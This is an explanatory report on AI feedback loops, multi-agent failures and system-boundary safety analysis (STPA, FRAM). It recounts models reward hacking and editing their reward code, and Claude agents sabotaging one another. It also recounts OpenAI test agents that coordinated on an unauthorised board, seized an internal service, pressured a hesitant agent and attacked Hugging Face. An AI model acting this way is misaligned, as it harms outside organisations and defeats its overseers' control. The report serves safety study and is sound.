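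One test is a game that a learning program plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point immediately but loses a full point in the next round. A program that always defects averages minus half a point per round, and one that always cooperates averages zero. The programs were supposed to maximise only their immediate reward, so defecting was the correct move. A program that cooperated failed the test, because it was giving up immediate reward to improve the situation it would face later.

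Programs with ordinary training almost always defected. The researchers then added an outer layer called population-based training, which runs many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate scored better because of their own earlier cooperation, so they multiplied. In large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate even though nobody had changed the reward. Q-learning, a common learning method, failed even without an outer layer, as it went on cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs.

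Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news service. Showing users a topic increased their interest in it, and users who liked the top article came back more often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but it also changed the readership and the readers' interests faster. The readership typically narrowed to one type of user within a few hundred steps.

Only the more capable recommenders exploited this. Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training when the recommender's accuracy was above 60 per cent, and less change below that level. This fits the worry that a training method that looks harmless may become harmful as models improve. But the neural networks were very small, and the researchers had built the drift in users' interests into the simulation.

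One proposed remedy is to move copies of the system between separate environments, so that no copy benefits from its own earlier actions. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its ordinary level in the simple tests, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. It did not work well in the news simulation.

Real recommenders and chatbots also learn from people whom they influence. A 2025 audit of Twitter/X, cited by Pérez-Ortiz (2026) in *Position*, found that ranking by engagement amplified emotional and hostile posts, and that users did not prefer the political posts it selected. This supports the idea that a system can score well on engagement without giving people what they want. It doesn't establish that the ranking changed what they want, which is the effect in the simulation.

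*Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement?* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a loop in which users rate agreeable answers higher, training on those ratings makes the chatbot more agreeable, and people then use it more. Laperruque worries that police officers will prefer software that writes flattering reports of their conduct. The mechanism is plausible, but the article is a commentator's warning and includes no measurements of such a loop.

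### Feedback within a single task

A model can also react to its own effects without any retraining. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, describe an AI agent meant to increase engagement on Twitter. The agent reads its earlier tweets and makes the next ones more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. They call this in-context reward hacking because the model pursues a goal in a way that causes harmful side effects, using only the information in its context.

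They study two forms of it. In output-refinement, the model keeps revising what it produces, as with the tweets. In policy-refinement, it changes how it approaches the task. Suppose the AI agent in our managed building aims to reduce complaints. It could rewrite its replies to tenants until they are reassuring enough to stop the complaints, or it could start closing complaints before anyone has inspected the room. Either would lower the number of complaints, but a frail tenant could still be living in a cold room.

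Pan and colleagues argue that tests on a fixed set of questions miss the worst of this behaviour, because the questions don't change in response to the answers. The first tweet might pass any toxicity test, so a tester would have to let the agent post, give it the engagement figures and examine the later tweets.

*Honesty to Subterfuge* provides evidence that models need little encouragement to game their tasks. In earlier research, models trained on a series of tasks with exploitable scoring went on to cheat in more serious ways, such as editing the code that calculated their reward. In the new experiments, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two public OpenAI models trained to be helpful, harmless and honest, sometimes gamed their tasks after repeatedly reflecting on their previous attempts, with no special training. When the researchers included such reflection in GPT-4o-mini's training, the model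 became more likely to learn strategies for gaming its tasks, up to editing its own reward.

So a strategy that a model discovers during a task can become a habit through training. This result is more relevant to current AI than the 2020 study because it comes from language models rather than small networks. However, the tasks were artificial, and the researchers designed them to allow cheating.

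The two kinds of loop also call for different safeguards. A developer can inspect the new data before retraining a model and test the new version afterwards. An agent may read the effects of its last action within seconds, so its safeguards have to work while it is running.

### Training on model-generated data

Developers increasingly train new models on the output of earlier ones, partly because high-quality human data is scarce. Repeating this can cause model collapse, in which each generation drifts further from the original data and rare features tend to disappear.

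The simplest cause is chance. Suppose one sentence in a hundred contains a certain rare word. Even if a model has learned this frequency perfectly, a sample of 100 of its sentences has a 37 per cent chance of missing the word. If the next model is trained only on a sample that lacks the word, it won't learn the word, and neither will any model trained only on its output.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two further sources of error: models that cannot represent the data exactly, and training that does not find the best available model. It calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and reports a proof that keeping a high enough share of real data is critical for stability.

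Researchers disagree about whether mixing in real data prevents the decline. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes results on both sides. Some theorists have proved that training stays stable if the first model is accurate enough and the share of real data stays high. Others have found that collapse persists in mixed data, or that keeping all earlier data only delays it.

Hardt's paper includes an optimistic calculation. In each round, a share f of the training data is fresh real data, and the rest comes from the latest model. If every model learns its training data perfectly, each round multiplies the gap between the model and the real data by 1 − f. With 10 per cent real data, the gap falls to about 35 per cent of its original size after ten rounds. The gap still closes if the share of real data shrinks towards zero, provided that the sum of the shares over all rounds grows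 without limit.

Results from experiments with image-generation methods look worse. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a test on artificial data, also with 10 per cent fresh data in each round, in which errors accumulated and the model's output became increasingly dispersed.

These results are compatible, because Hardt's calculation leaves out the errors that finite samples and imperfect training add in every round. Suppose each round adds an error of size e. The gap then follows this rule:

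next gap = (1 − f) × gap + e

The error settles at e/f, which for 10 per cent real data is ten times the error of a single round. This is the earlier formula for a constant push on a loop with a gain of 0.9. Researchers could disagree about whether the real data has prevented collapse, because the error stops growing but the model still ends up much worse than one trained on real data alone. The rule is a simplification, because a poor model may add larger errors than a good one.

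Keeping all earlier data, instead of replacing it each round, protects the rare word because the original sentences remain, but it also preserves old mistakes. In Hardt's model, if 10 per cent of each new batch is real, halving the remaining gap eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds. For the simple task of estimating a bell curve, *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) gives an exact condition on how the share of generated data may change from round to round without causing collapse. Its method treats real and generated data alike, which matters because developers often can't tell them apart.

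Small amounts of synthetic data seem fairly safe over a few rounds of training. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) found that models kept their performance with 10 to 20 per cent synthetic data over one to three rounds. The well-known demonstrations of collapse used only synthetic data for five to ten generations, so neither set of experiments covers the wide range of conditions in between.

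In all this work, the researchers calculated the loop's behaviour or ran the loop themselves. The web is a harder case because it contains text from many companies' models and nobody controls the mixture. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a way to detect synthetic text in training data, notes that existing remedies assume that the developer controls the loop, knows which model produced the data, or has labels, such as which answers are correct. Labels can help a great deal, since checking generated answers adds information that the earlier model lacked. A developer who collects unlabelled web pages may have none of these advantages and would not know the value of f.

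## What happens when many AI agents share one environment?

Besides sharing the text on the web, AI agents may edit the same files or trade in the same market, so a change that one agent makes becomes part of the environment for the rest.

Suppose every flat in our managed building gets its own AI agent, and all the flats draw hot water from one boiler. When one agent turns up its heating, slightly less heat reaches the other flats, so their agents turn theirs up too. An engineer who tested any one of these agents in an otherwise empty building would find nothing wrong with it.

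### Coordination through traces

In 1959, the French biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word "stigmergy" for the way termites coordinate their building without a plan or a leader. When a termite drops a pellet of soil, other termites become more likely to drop theirs beside it, and the pile grows into a pillar. Similarly, an ant that has found food marks its path home with scent, and other ants follow the path and mark it again. Each animal responds to what others have left in the surroundings, so they can coordinate without meeting.

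An AI agent's traces can be files, prices or entries in a log. How far a trace spreads depends on the number of agents as well as on what each agent is like. Suppose an agent that reads a trace has a 2 per cent chance of acting on it and leaving a new one. If ten agents read each trace, it leads to 0.2 new ones on average, and a single trace produces about 1.25 in total, counting itself. If a hundred agents read each trace, it leads to two new ones on average, and the number grows until there are no new readers. This average, the loop gain, has risen from 0.2 to 2 although the agents are the same. Someone who tests one agent in an environment with no traces to respond to can't measure either figure.

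### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Automated trading provides an earlier case. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The two regulators responsible, the SEC and the CFTC, published a joint report that September with this timeline:

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aims for 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. |
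| 2.41 to 2.44 | High-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts only briefly, sell some of what they have bought. The futures price falls by about 3 per cent. |
| 2.45:13 to 2.45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, but their combined holding rises by only about 200. |
| 2.45:28 | The futures exchange pauses trading for five seconds. The price then steadies and begins to recover. |
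| 2.40 to 3.00 | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2.40 level. |
| About 3.00 | Most prices are back to normal. |

The fund's program set its selling speed by trading volume. But its own sales led other programs to resell the contracts, which raised the volume, so it sold faster. If each contract it sold led to n contracts of trading in the next minute, its sales would be multiplied by 0.09n every minute, and the loop gain would exceed 1 once n passed 11. The five-second pause interrupted the loop without changing any of the programs. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) cite the crash as a case of automated systems causing instability by interacting, and argue that systems can each succeed at their own task and still fail together.

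People still disagree about the cause. CME Group, which owns the exchange, objected that the fund had made up less than 9 per cent of trading while its program ran, and had sold more than half of its contracts as prices were recovering. Economists led by Andrei Kirilenko found that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. In 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from home in London, with misleading other traders by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. The authorities said he had contributed to the crash, but also that he had switched off his main program just before the steepest fall.

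Much of this dispute is about what started the fall. A market with high loop gain amplifies many different triggers, so identifying the actual trigger would not explain why prices fell so far. Kirilenko's finding also suggests that behaviour that was harmless on earlier days became part of a crash once the market around it changed.

### Mechanisms, and some experiments with shared workspaces

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort group failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. The survey also lists seven risk factors, and four of them depend heavily on what the agents share:

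- **Network effects.** A small change in the agents or their connections greatly changes the group's behaviour, for example because an error passes from one agent to the next.
- **Destabilising dynamics.** Agents that adapt to each other produce feedback loops, cycles or chaos.
- **Emergent agency.** The group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- **Multi-agent security.** Several agents can mount attacks that one could not, and one compromised agent can expose others.

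Hammond and colleagues observed that developers were testing AI systems in isolation even though the systems would soon interact. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, wrote that this had changed only a little by August 2026. Anderson found just two examples of group tests in the reports that companies publish with new models.

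The same month, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) described experiments in which Claude agents shared a workspace or a market. In one, three copies of the same model each had to translate a program on a shared server into a different programming language, without knowing about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon treated each other's changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage each other, for instance by disabling accounts. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model. The newer Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent forcing the others out or without a settlement. The more capable Mythos models were not always gentler, and often locked the others out before making peace.

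In another experiment, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the queue accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. A single agent doing this might have caused no trouble.

Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell identical goods. When the agents could exchange private messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. This is stigmergy in the strict sense, since the prices were the only traces.

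A group of agents can also perform worse than a single agent with the same information. Anthropic gave each of four agents some of the facts needed for a decision, and the facts they had in common pointed to the wrong choice. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models only 17 to 36 per cent.

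The agents in these experiments were copies of one model with similar instructions. Anthropic expects that agents in the outside world will vary more, because they will have different makers and experience, but will still behave more alike than people would.

### When similar agents fail together

Similarity between agents affects how their risks add up. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.1 per cent chance of misbehaving on any given day. On average, one agent misbehaves per day. If the failures are independent, a hundred agents almost never misbehave on the same day. If every agent reads the same file and responds in the same way, none misbehave on most days, but about once in three years all 1,000 misbehave together. The average is the same, but the second case is much worse if the harm depends on agents acting at once.

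Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 covers events up to 15 July. The blogger thezvi (2026) explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's report treats misalignment as a property of a particular computation in a particular context, adds up the expected catastrophic harm from all such computations, and rates the total risk as low. Anthropic also discloses a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. thezvi accepts that the sum is correct by definition but doubts that it is useful. When agents share a workspace, the harm from one computation depends on what the other agents are doing, so nobody can estimate the terms one at a time. Anderson considers Anthropic's report generally thoughtful but thinks it underestimates the risk of many agents failing together.

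### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. The test gives an agent software with a particular flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done.

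METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board inside a shared internal service, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on the public GPT-5.6 Sol.

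ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be beaten in the intended way. The main board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent assigned one of these programs left a request for help in the shared service. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Within four hours the agents had a general way to cheat, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood investigator. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have got full marks simply by submitting the flag.

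Hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive a check that did not exist. One agent with a large budget issued about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents gave up their own chance of passing so that the group could learn from the result. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and METR judges that the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

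On 11 July, after agents had found and confirmed a way to reach private data at Hugging Face, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many agents stopped at the same moment for reasons the investigators don't know. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

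OpenAI and the investigators agreed to exclude from the investigation the company's safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, although METR states that it removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the text notes. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors and often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reading about, and METR cannot rule out that it lied. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, apparently only as small tests.

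### The agent, the message board and the company

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns of misbehaviour. Two of them, cheating to earn a higher score and persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, are visible in a single agent. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from that set. An analyst who studied only one agent could reasonably recommend removing impossible tasks and training agents to give up, but could not explain why hundreds of agents targeted the same company on the same day.

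The other two patterns, unauthorised communication and the adoption of other agents' goals, are visible only if the analysis includes what the agents shared. OpenAI found that communication often began when an agent left a note as a memory aid and other agents came across it. This resembles stigmergy, although agents soon used the board to send messages to particular agents. The board also served as a shared memory. When an agent's computer reset, the agent lost its recent work, but its messages stayed on the board.

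Messages could also pressure an agent that hesitated. One agent paused after writing in its reasoning that its instructions did not cover Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

METR thinks the group of agents reached milestones that a single agent probably could not have reached, even with a very long run, partly because some experiments destroyed the run of the agent that carried them out. METR adds that coordination may have distracted the agents as well as helped them.

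Training created a slower feedback loop. Agents had built an earlier message board in May, and OpenAI trained the research model while that board existed. Unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. OpenAI believes this communication began as a by-product of training agents to work together on tasks where they were allowed to.

The widest boundary includes OpenAI's response. An internal team noticed message-board activity in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board, but OpenAI's on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the shared service and brought it down. OpenAI then discovered that agents had taken control of the service. It rebuilt the service and resumed its tests on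 7 July. The rebuild happened to erase the old board, but agents had a new one the next day. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

The leaders responsible for the July response did not know how significant the agents' communication was, although others in the company had seen it. In STAMP's terms, their model was of a compromised service, so they repaired the service, but they also had to control a group of agents that could rebuild whatever the repair erased. OpenAI maintains that the safeguards on its released products, which it had switched off for these tests, would have detected the activity. METR did not examine the company's response, so this part relies on OpenAI's own account.

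### Faulty models, poor security or a group effect?

These events can be read more simply as failures of test design. In *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, Chaos Labs attributes breaches mostly to bad test construction when a developer gives an agent internet access but tells it that it is offline, though Chaos Labs says each case should be judged on its own facts. Better isolation would have kept OpenAI's agents from finding each other, whatever their dispositions.

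There is also good evidence that single models were at fault. Anthropic reports that each of its cybersecurity incidents, in which models attacked real organisations during tests, involved one Claude agent that never tried to coordinate with other agents. In May, an OpenAI agent that was allowed to access the web used a stranger's leaked credentials to look for a file on Hugging Face, apparently on its own initiative.

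Selection makes the group's influence look stronger than it was. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, only 6 per cent of them (1,200) were on the board. Although 90 per cent of those joined the attack, we can infer little from this about how a typical agent would have responded.

Cooperation does not always make agents more capable for the same amount of computing. Anthropic had 45 agents search for software flaws together, and they were about as efficient as agents working separately in the code that both searched. The group found 266 flaws in total, while the separate agents found 21 with about a quarter of the computing, but roughly half of the group's finds were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search. Anderson replies that real attackers gain more from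 working together, because they can do more before the defenders react.

These points show that the message board was not the only cause of the misbehaviour, but they are a weaker argument against studying groups. A security failure let the agents share an environment, and sharing it then affected what they did, so both explanations can be true. Isolation is also mainly a remedy for tests, because agents that work in a shared codebase or market need access to it. Anthropic's agents, for example, fought over a server they were all allowed to use.

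The truces between Mythos 5 agents suggest that better models would help too, but Anthropic could only discover that difference between models by putting several agents on one server.

The most direct way to measure the board's effect would be to run the same agents on the same tasks with and without it. METR could not do this because OpenAI had deactivated the research model after the incident. A smaller test would be to plant a note from another agent in a single agent's environment and count how often the agent acts on it. This would measure the rate given as 2 per cent in the earlier example, but not how a group would behave once the notes began to multiply.

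## How have analysts drawn the boundary around frontier AI?

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had a known harm to explain, but analysts can also choose a boundary before anything goes wrong and look for ways the system inside it could cause a loss. Several have recently done this for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Two of the studies below use the hazard analysis method STPA, which is easiest to follow on a small case.

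### The four steps of STPA

Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios. We can apply these steps to the managed building after an AI agent has replaced its thermostats.

To define the purpose of the analysis, the analysts ask the people with a stake in the building what they could not accept losing. The tenants might name their health, and the company its rental income. The analysts then draw the boundary and list the hazards. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) also includes drawing the boundary in this step. A loss can happen outside the boundary, but a hazard must be a state of the system inside it, so moving the boundary changes the hazards even if the losses stay the same. As with the thermostat, a cold room can be on the list only if the room is inside the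 boundary. If the organisation is inside too, the list can include a complaint about cold that staff leave unread for a day.

Leveson and Thomas suggest keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards. They also tell analysts to write down any losses they deliberately exclude.

The control structure is a diagram of who or what controls each process, by what actions and with what feedback. If the boundary includes only the machine, the diagram has one loop, in which the agent commands a heater and reads a sensor. Including the environment adds the room and the tenant, who opens windows and sends messages. Including the organisation adds the manager, who is above the agent and can change its instructions or switch it off, and the owners, who are above the manager and set the budget. Gaps in the diagram are also useful, such as a missing arrow from the tenant directly to the manager.

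The analysts then check each control action for the four kinds of error that Dobbe describes. Whether an action is unsafe depends on the context. Even switching the agent off can be unsafe. If a manager does it on a freezing night, the whole building could go cold unless something else takes over the heating. Analysts who model only the machine would not list this action, because the manager is outside their system.

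Finally, they look for the reasons behind each unsafe action or hazard. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, organise this step around four questions about where the loop went wrong. Applied to a room that is too cold, they give these scenarios:

| Where the loop went wrong | Example | Smallest boundary that contains the cause |
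|---|---|---|
| The controller had correct information but acted unsafely | The agent puts saving fuel ahead of warmth | Machine alone, unless the company told it to cut bills |
| The controller had late or false information | A lamp warms the sensor | Machine and environment |
| The controller chose the right action, but it never took effect | The connection to the heater is down | Machine alone |
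| The action took effect, but the process responded unexpectedly | The heater runs while the window is open | Machine and environment |

If the boundary includes the organisation, the analysts can ask the same questions about the manager's actions. The manager might know the room is cold and still send nobody, because the repair budget has run out.

### A boundary around the AI developer

Carlucci and colleagues apply STPA and two related methods to a company that uses its own advanced AI to write code. They draw the system boundary around the company, leaving out customers and the general public. The system includes the coding agent, the engineers who give it work, the people and programs that check the results, the executives responsible for safety, and the company's code. It therefore covers the machine, its organisation and the part of the environment that the company owns.

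Carlucci and colleagues based their imaginary company mainly on documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and on laws in California and the European Union. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes to the company's code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployment processes in time to prevent serious harm to the organisation or society.

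They first considered estimating the probability of such a state. An analyst would have to break the path to it into steps and put a number on each, but there is no established way to do this, and no catastrophic case has occurred from which to calculate a rate. They also rejected older methods such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to a part that failed. A company might lose control gradually, with no broken part and no clear triggering event. They settled on three methods that ask different questions:

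- **STECA** (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) takes a written plan for controlling something and looks for what the plan leaves out.
- **STPA** looks for ways in which the control actions could be unsafe.
- **FRAM** (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) looks for ways in which ordinary variation in daily work could add up to danger, even if every control works as designed.

### Who has the authority to stop a model?

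STECA needs a document that sets out who controls what, and AI developers do not publish one. Carlucci and colleagues compiled their own from the companies' safety frameworks and risk reports, and from the law. They listed 21 control relationships and noted who acts in each, what they act on, and what feedback they receive. Where the sources named nobody, they recorded a gap.

Four control actions had no named controller:

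- owning and updating the policy on which sensitive resources the model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of AI, and writing the quarterly summaries that California's law SB 53 requires
- pausing or restricting a model that has lost the company's confidence, or giving its work to a weaker, trusted model or to people
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator, which SB 53 requires within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent

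The public documents describe in some detail the mechanisms that enforce rules on an AI agent, but they rarely identify who writes and updates those rules.

Carlucci and colleagues also find that an executive-level safety officer can expand a model's use by authorising temporary internal deployment before a full audit, but they find nobody with a matching power to reduce it. However, their own list gives the same officer "scaling decisions", which include restricting the scope of deployment. The list does lack a named person who can pause or restrict a model once it is in use, but that authority is already among the four actions without a controller, so this is not a separate gap.

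Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company may well have such a person and not disclose it. Their result concerns what outsiders can check. After OpenAI's alert of June 2026, for example, the agents' run continued. If Carlucci and colleagues have read the public record correctly, an outsider could not have learned from that record who had the authority to stop the run.

### Delays and a loop through the codebase

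In their STPA, Carlucci and colleagues reduce the company to three controllers of its code: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the coding agent. In one unsafe control action, the safety team shuts down an agent too late, after it has produced something harmful. The team might have recognised the problem but had to wait for the company's decision procedure, or it might have received the information late. Either delay could occur without any component failing, and testing the model would not reveal it because it arises in the company.

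They used a language model to generate about 250 such scenarios and another instance of the same model to group them into about 30 types. They treat the results as candidates for a real company to check and do not rank them, because they had no data on how often each one happens.

Using FRAM, the analysts found a case of feedback through the environment. The agent's code becomes part of the codebase, which the agent reads before its next task. Over months, the agent also writes a growing share of the tests and documentation that people use to judge new code. If the agent has a systematic bias, those tests and documentation can come to share it, even when every review goes to plan. Someone who examined a single task would miss this, because the loop closes only when the agent reads its earlier work.

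Carlucci and colleagues have not shown that this is happening anywhere. FRAM is meant for observing how people really work, but they had only public descriptions of how companies intend to work. FRAM also assumes that people and machines work as well as they can in imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that works against its controls.

### The cost of leaving out society's losses

The analysis covers six losses: intellectual property, the integrity of the company's ethical standards and safety policies, reputation, revenue or shareholder value, legal compliance, and human control over the company's infrastructure or code. It does not include injury or death. Carlucci and colleagues regard society as a separate, higher-level stakeholder that the developer's outputs affect. They argue that mixing the two levels would blur the boundary and make the analysis too diffuse to produce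 actionable requirements.

Drawing the boundary at the developer's own edge has some merit. A safety team can build very little from the goal "prevent harm to humanity", and a company that can always stop its own agents protects outsiders as well as itself. But analysts who draw the boundary there can still include society's losses. Leveson and Thomas allow any loss that is unacceptable to a stakeholder, even if it depends on things outside the designers' control. The engineers of a chemical plant, for example, can count deaths among its neighbours as a loss and a release of chemicals as the hazard. An AI developer could similarly keep the boundary at its own edge and list deaths among the public as a loss.

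Leaving them out matters because STPA traces every hazard to a loss. If the developer's agents damage another company's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the damage counts in this analysis only if it affects the developer's reputation, income or legal position. None of the eight hazards mentions computers outside the company. Analysts can also use the losses to rank their results, and a company that did so with this list would weigh lost revenue but not harm to people outside the company. The omission also conflicts with Carlucci and colleagues' definition of loss of control, which includes serious harm to society.

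### An intelligence agency's monitoring agent

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues draw a tighter boundary around a single control loop, in which people oversee a process that contains an AI. Their worked example is an imaginary intelligence agency where an AI agent reads the chat messages of terrorism suspects and alerts an officer if it detects a planned bombing. Other staff check samples of its decisions, compare them with information from other sources, and can update the agent or take it out of service.

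The agent and the officer who receives its alerts are both part of the controlled process, while the staff who check the agent are the controllers, so colleagues can have different roles in the model. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a bombing threat that nobody has identified. The bombers are part of the environment, so the hazard has to be defined by what the agency fails to notice rather than by what the bombers do.

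One of their scenarios shows why the whole loop belongs inside the boundary. The controllers instruct the agent to flag every conversation containing a certain term. The agent learns that this would overwhelm the officers with false alarms, so it ignores the instruction. The controllers notice and force it to comply, which makes the officers more likely to miss a real threat. Someone who tested only whether the agent follows instructions would blame the agent and see the controllers' correction as the fix.

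The choice of losses here also reflects whose interests the analysts had in mind. The agency wants to limit false alarms, and one scenario mentions the people affected by them, but the formal list of losses contains only the bomb. An analyst who remembered the Dutch families wrongly accused of benefit fraud would probably add the arrest of an innocent person.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues also use "loss of control" more broadly than Carlucci and colleagues. For them, people have lost control when a system they are supposed to control operates outside its safety constraints. A missed bomb threat could qualify even if the agency can switch off the agent at any time.

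Their framework covers this one kind of loop, and only while the AI is in operation. They list several kinds of system that it does not yet fully address:

- systems with more than one AI agent
- AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, or that modify their own training or architecture
- systems in which no single controller exists
- systems whose controller is a combination of people and AI

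They also leave out the managers and regulators above the controllers, harm that arises between separate AI systems, and people who try to subvert control. The framework would therefore have to be extended before anyone could use it to analyse the attack on Hugging Face. They consider it an open question whether the approach can work for AI far more capable than people. They suggest that if no effective control structure is possible, trying to model one could at least show the designers that they should not build the system.

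### What a company vouches for and what it relies on

A boundary drawn for a safety decision also has to show the decision-maker which parts of the system somebody has checked. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) ask how people who approve an AI system can show that they understand it well enough. Among other things, these people must understand the "system-in-context", a description of what the safety argument is about. The paper's example is RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work beside people in factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software.

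RobotCorp's description has four parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| What RobotCorp assures | The agent as RobotCorp has configured it, with its supporting software and permissions; the controls on its code; changes to the robots that limit the harm from bad code; monitoring of the agent's effects on other company systems |
| What RobotCorp relies on but does not assure | The Gemini model as Google supplies it, the internet, RobotCorp's corporate functions, laws and regulators, the decision-maker |
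| What is out of scope | Deliberate misuse by people near the robots; effects on the rest of the industry |
| How the system may change | The safety claim covers three months. If RobotCorp changes the model version, supporting software or permissions, the agent loses the right to add code to the products until the company has validated it again |

Most boundary descriptions have only an inside and an outside. RobotCorp's description also identifies the things outside the boundary that the safety argument depends on, much as Jackson's formula does with its environment assumptions. The part about change is useful for AI because suppliers often update models, and a safety argument may no longer apply after an update. But it cannot capture every change. The person who played the decision-maker for this part of the trial pointed out that an agent may grow more capable as it becomes familiar with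 the code and its reviewers, with no new version to trigger a check.

The team tested the approach by role-playing as safety expert and decision-maker over 12 weeks. They began with a safety case in which Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, argued that Gemini could not cause severe harm through scheming (secretly pursuing aims of its own). That case covered use inside Google and assumed Google's oversight, which a customer does not receive with the model. Its threshold for severe harm was also too high for RobotCorp. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues take "severe" in Google's case to mean more than $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep financial harm below $10 million.

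The team concluded that nobody could make a sound case for deploying the agent as first described. They then widened the system to include the software development process, the way the company learns from experience and the robots' surroundings. This gave them more places to put controls, and they judged that a case had become feasible. However, they also made the decision less demanding, since RobotCorp's managers would now decide only whether to invest in more controls and evidence, and leave deployment for later. Because the team made both changes in the same trial, we can't tell how much the wider boundary achieved. They also had not yet gathered evidence that the new controls would work.

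Analysts can also make a weak argument look sound by narrowing the system boundary to exclude inconvenient facts. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues include this among their questions for reviewers: "Does the case become coherent only by narrowing the system boundary?" RobotCorp's team left some harm outside the boundary, such as the possibility that a whole industry comes to accept AI-written code in dangerous products. But they recorded the omission and assigned it to a later question, whether the company was making the right decision.

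They recommend that AI developers give customers a safety case for the model as a component, including the conditions under which the case holds. Suppliers of railway and car components already do this. RobotCorp would then receive Google's assumption about Google's own overseers as a written condition, and could meet it or choose another model.

### METR's assessment of four companies

These three analyses concern imaginary organisations, but METR has assessed real ones. Its first Frontier Risk Report, dated 19 May 2026 in METR's *Featured Research*, covers February and March. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evaluators had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information such as how the companies used those models themselves.

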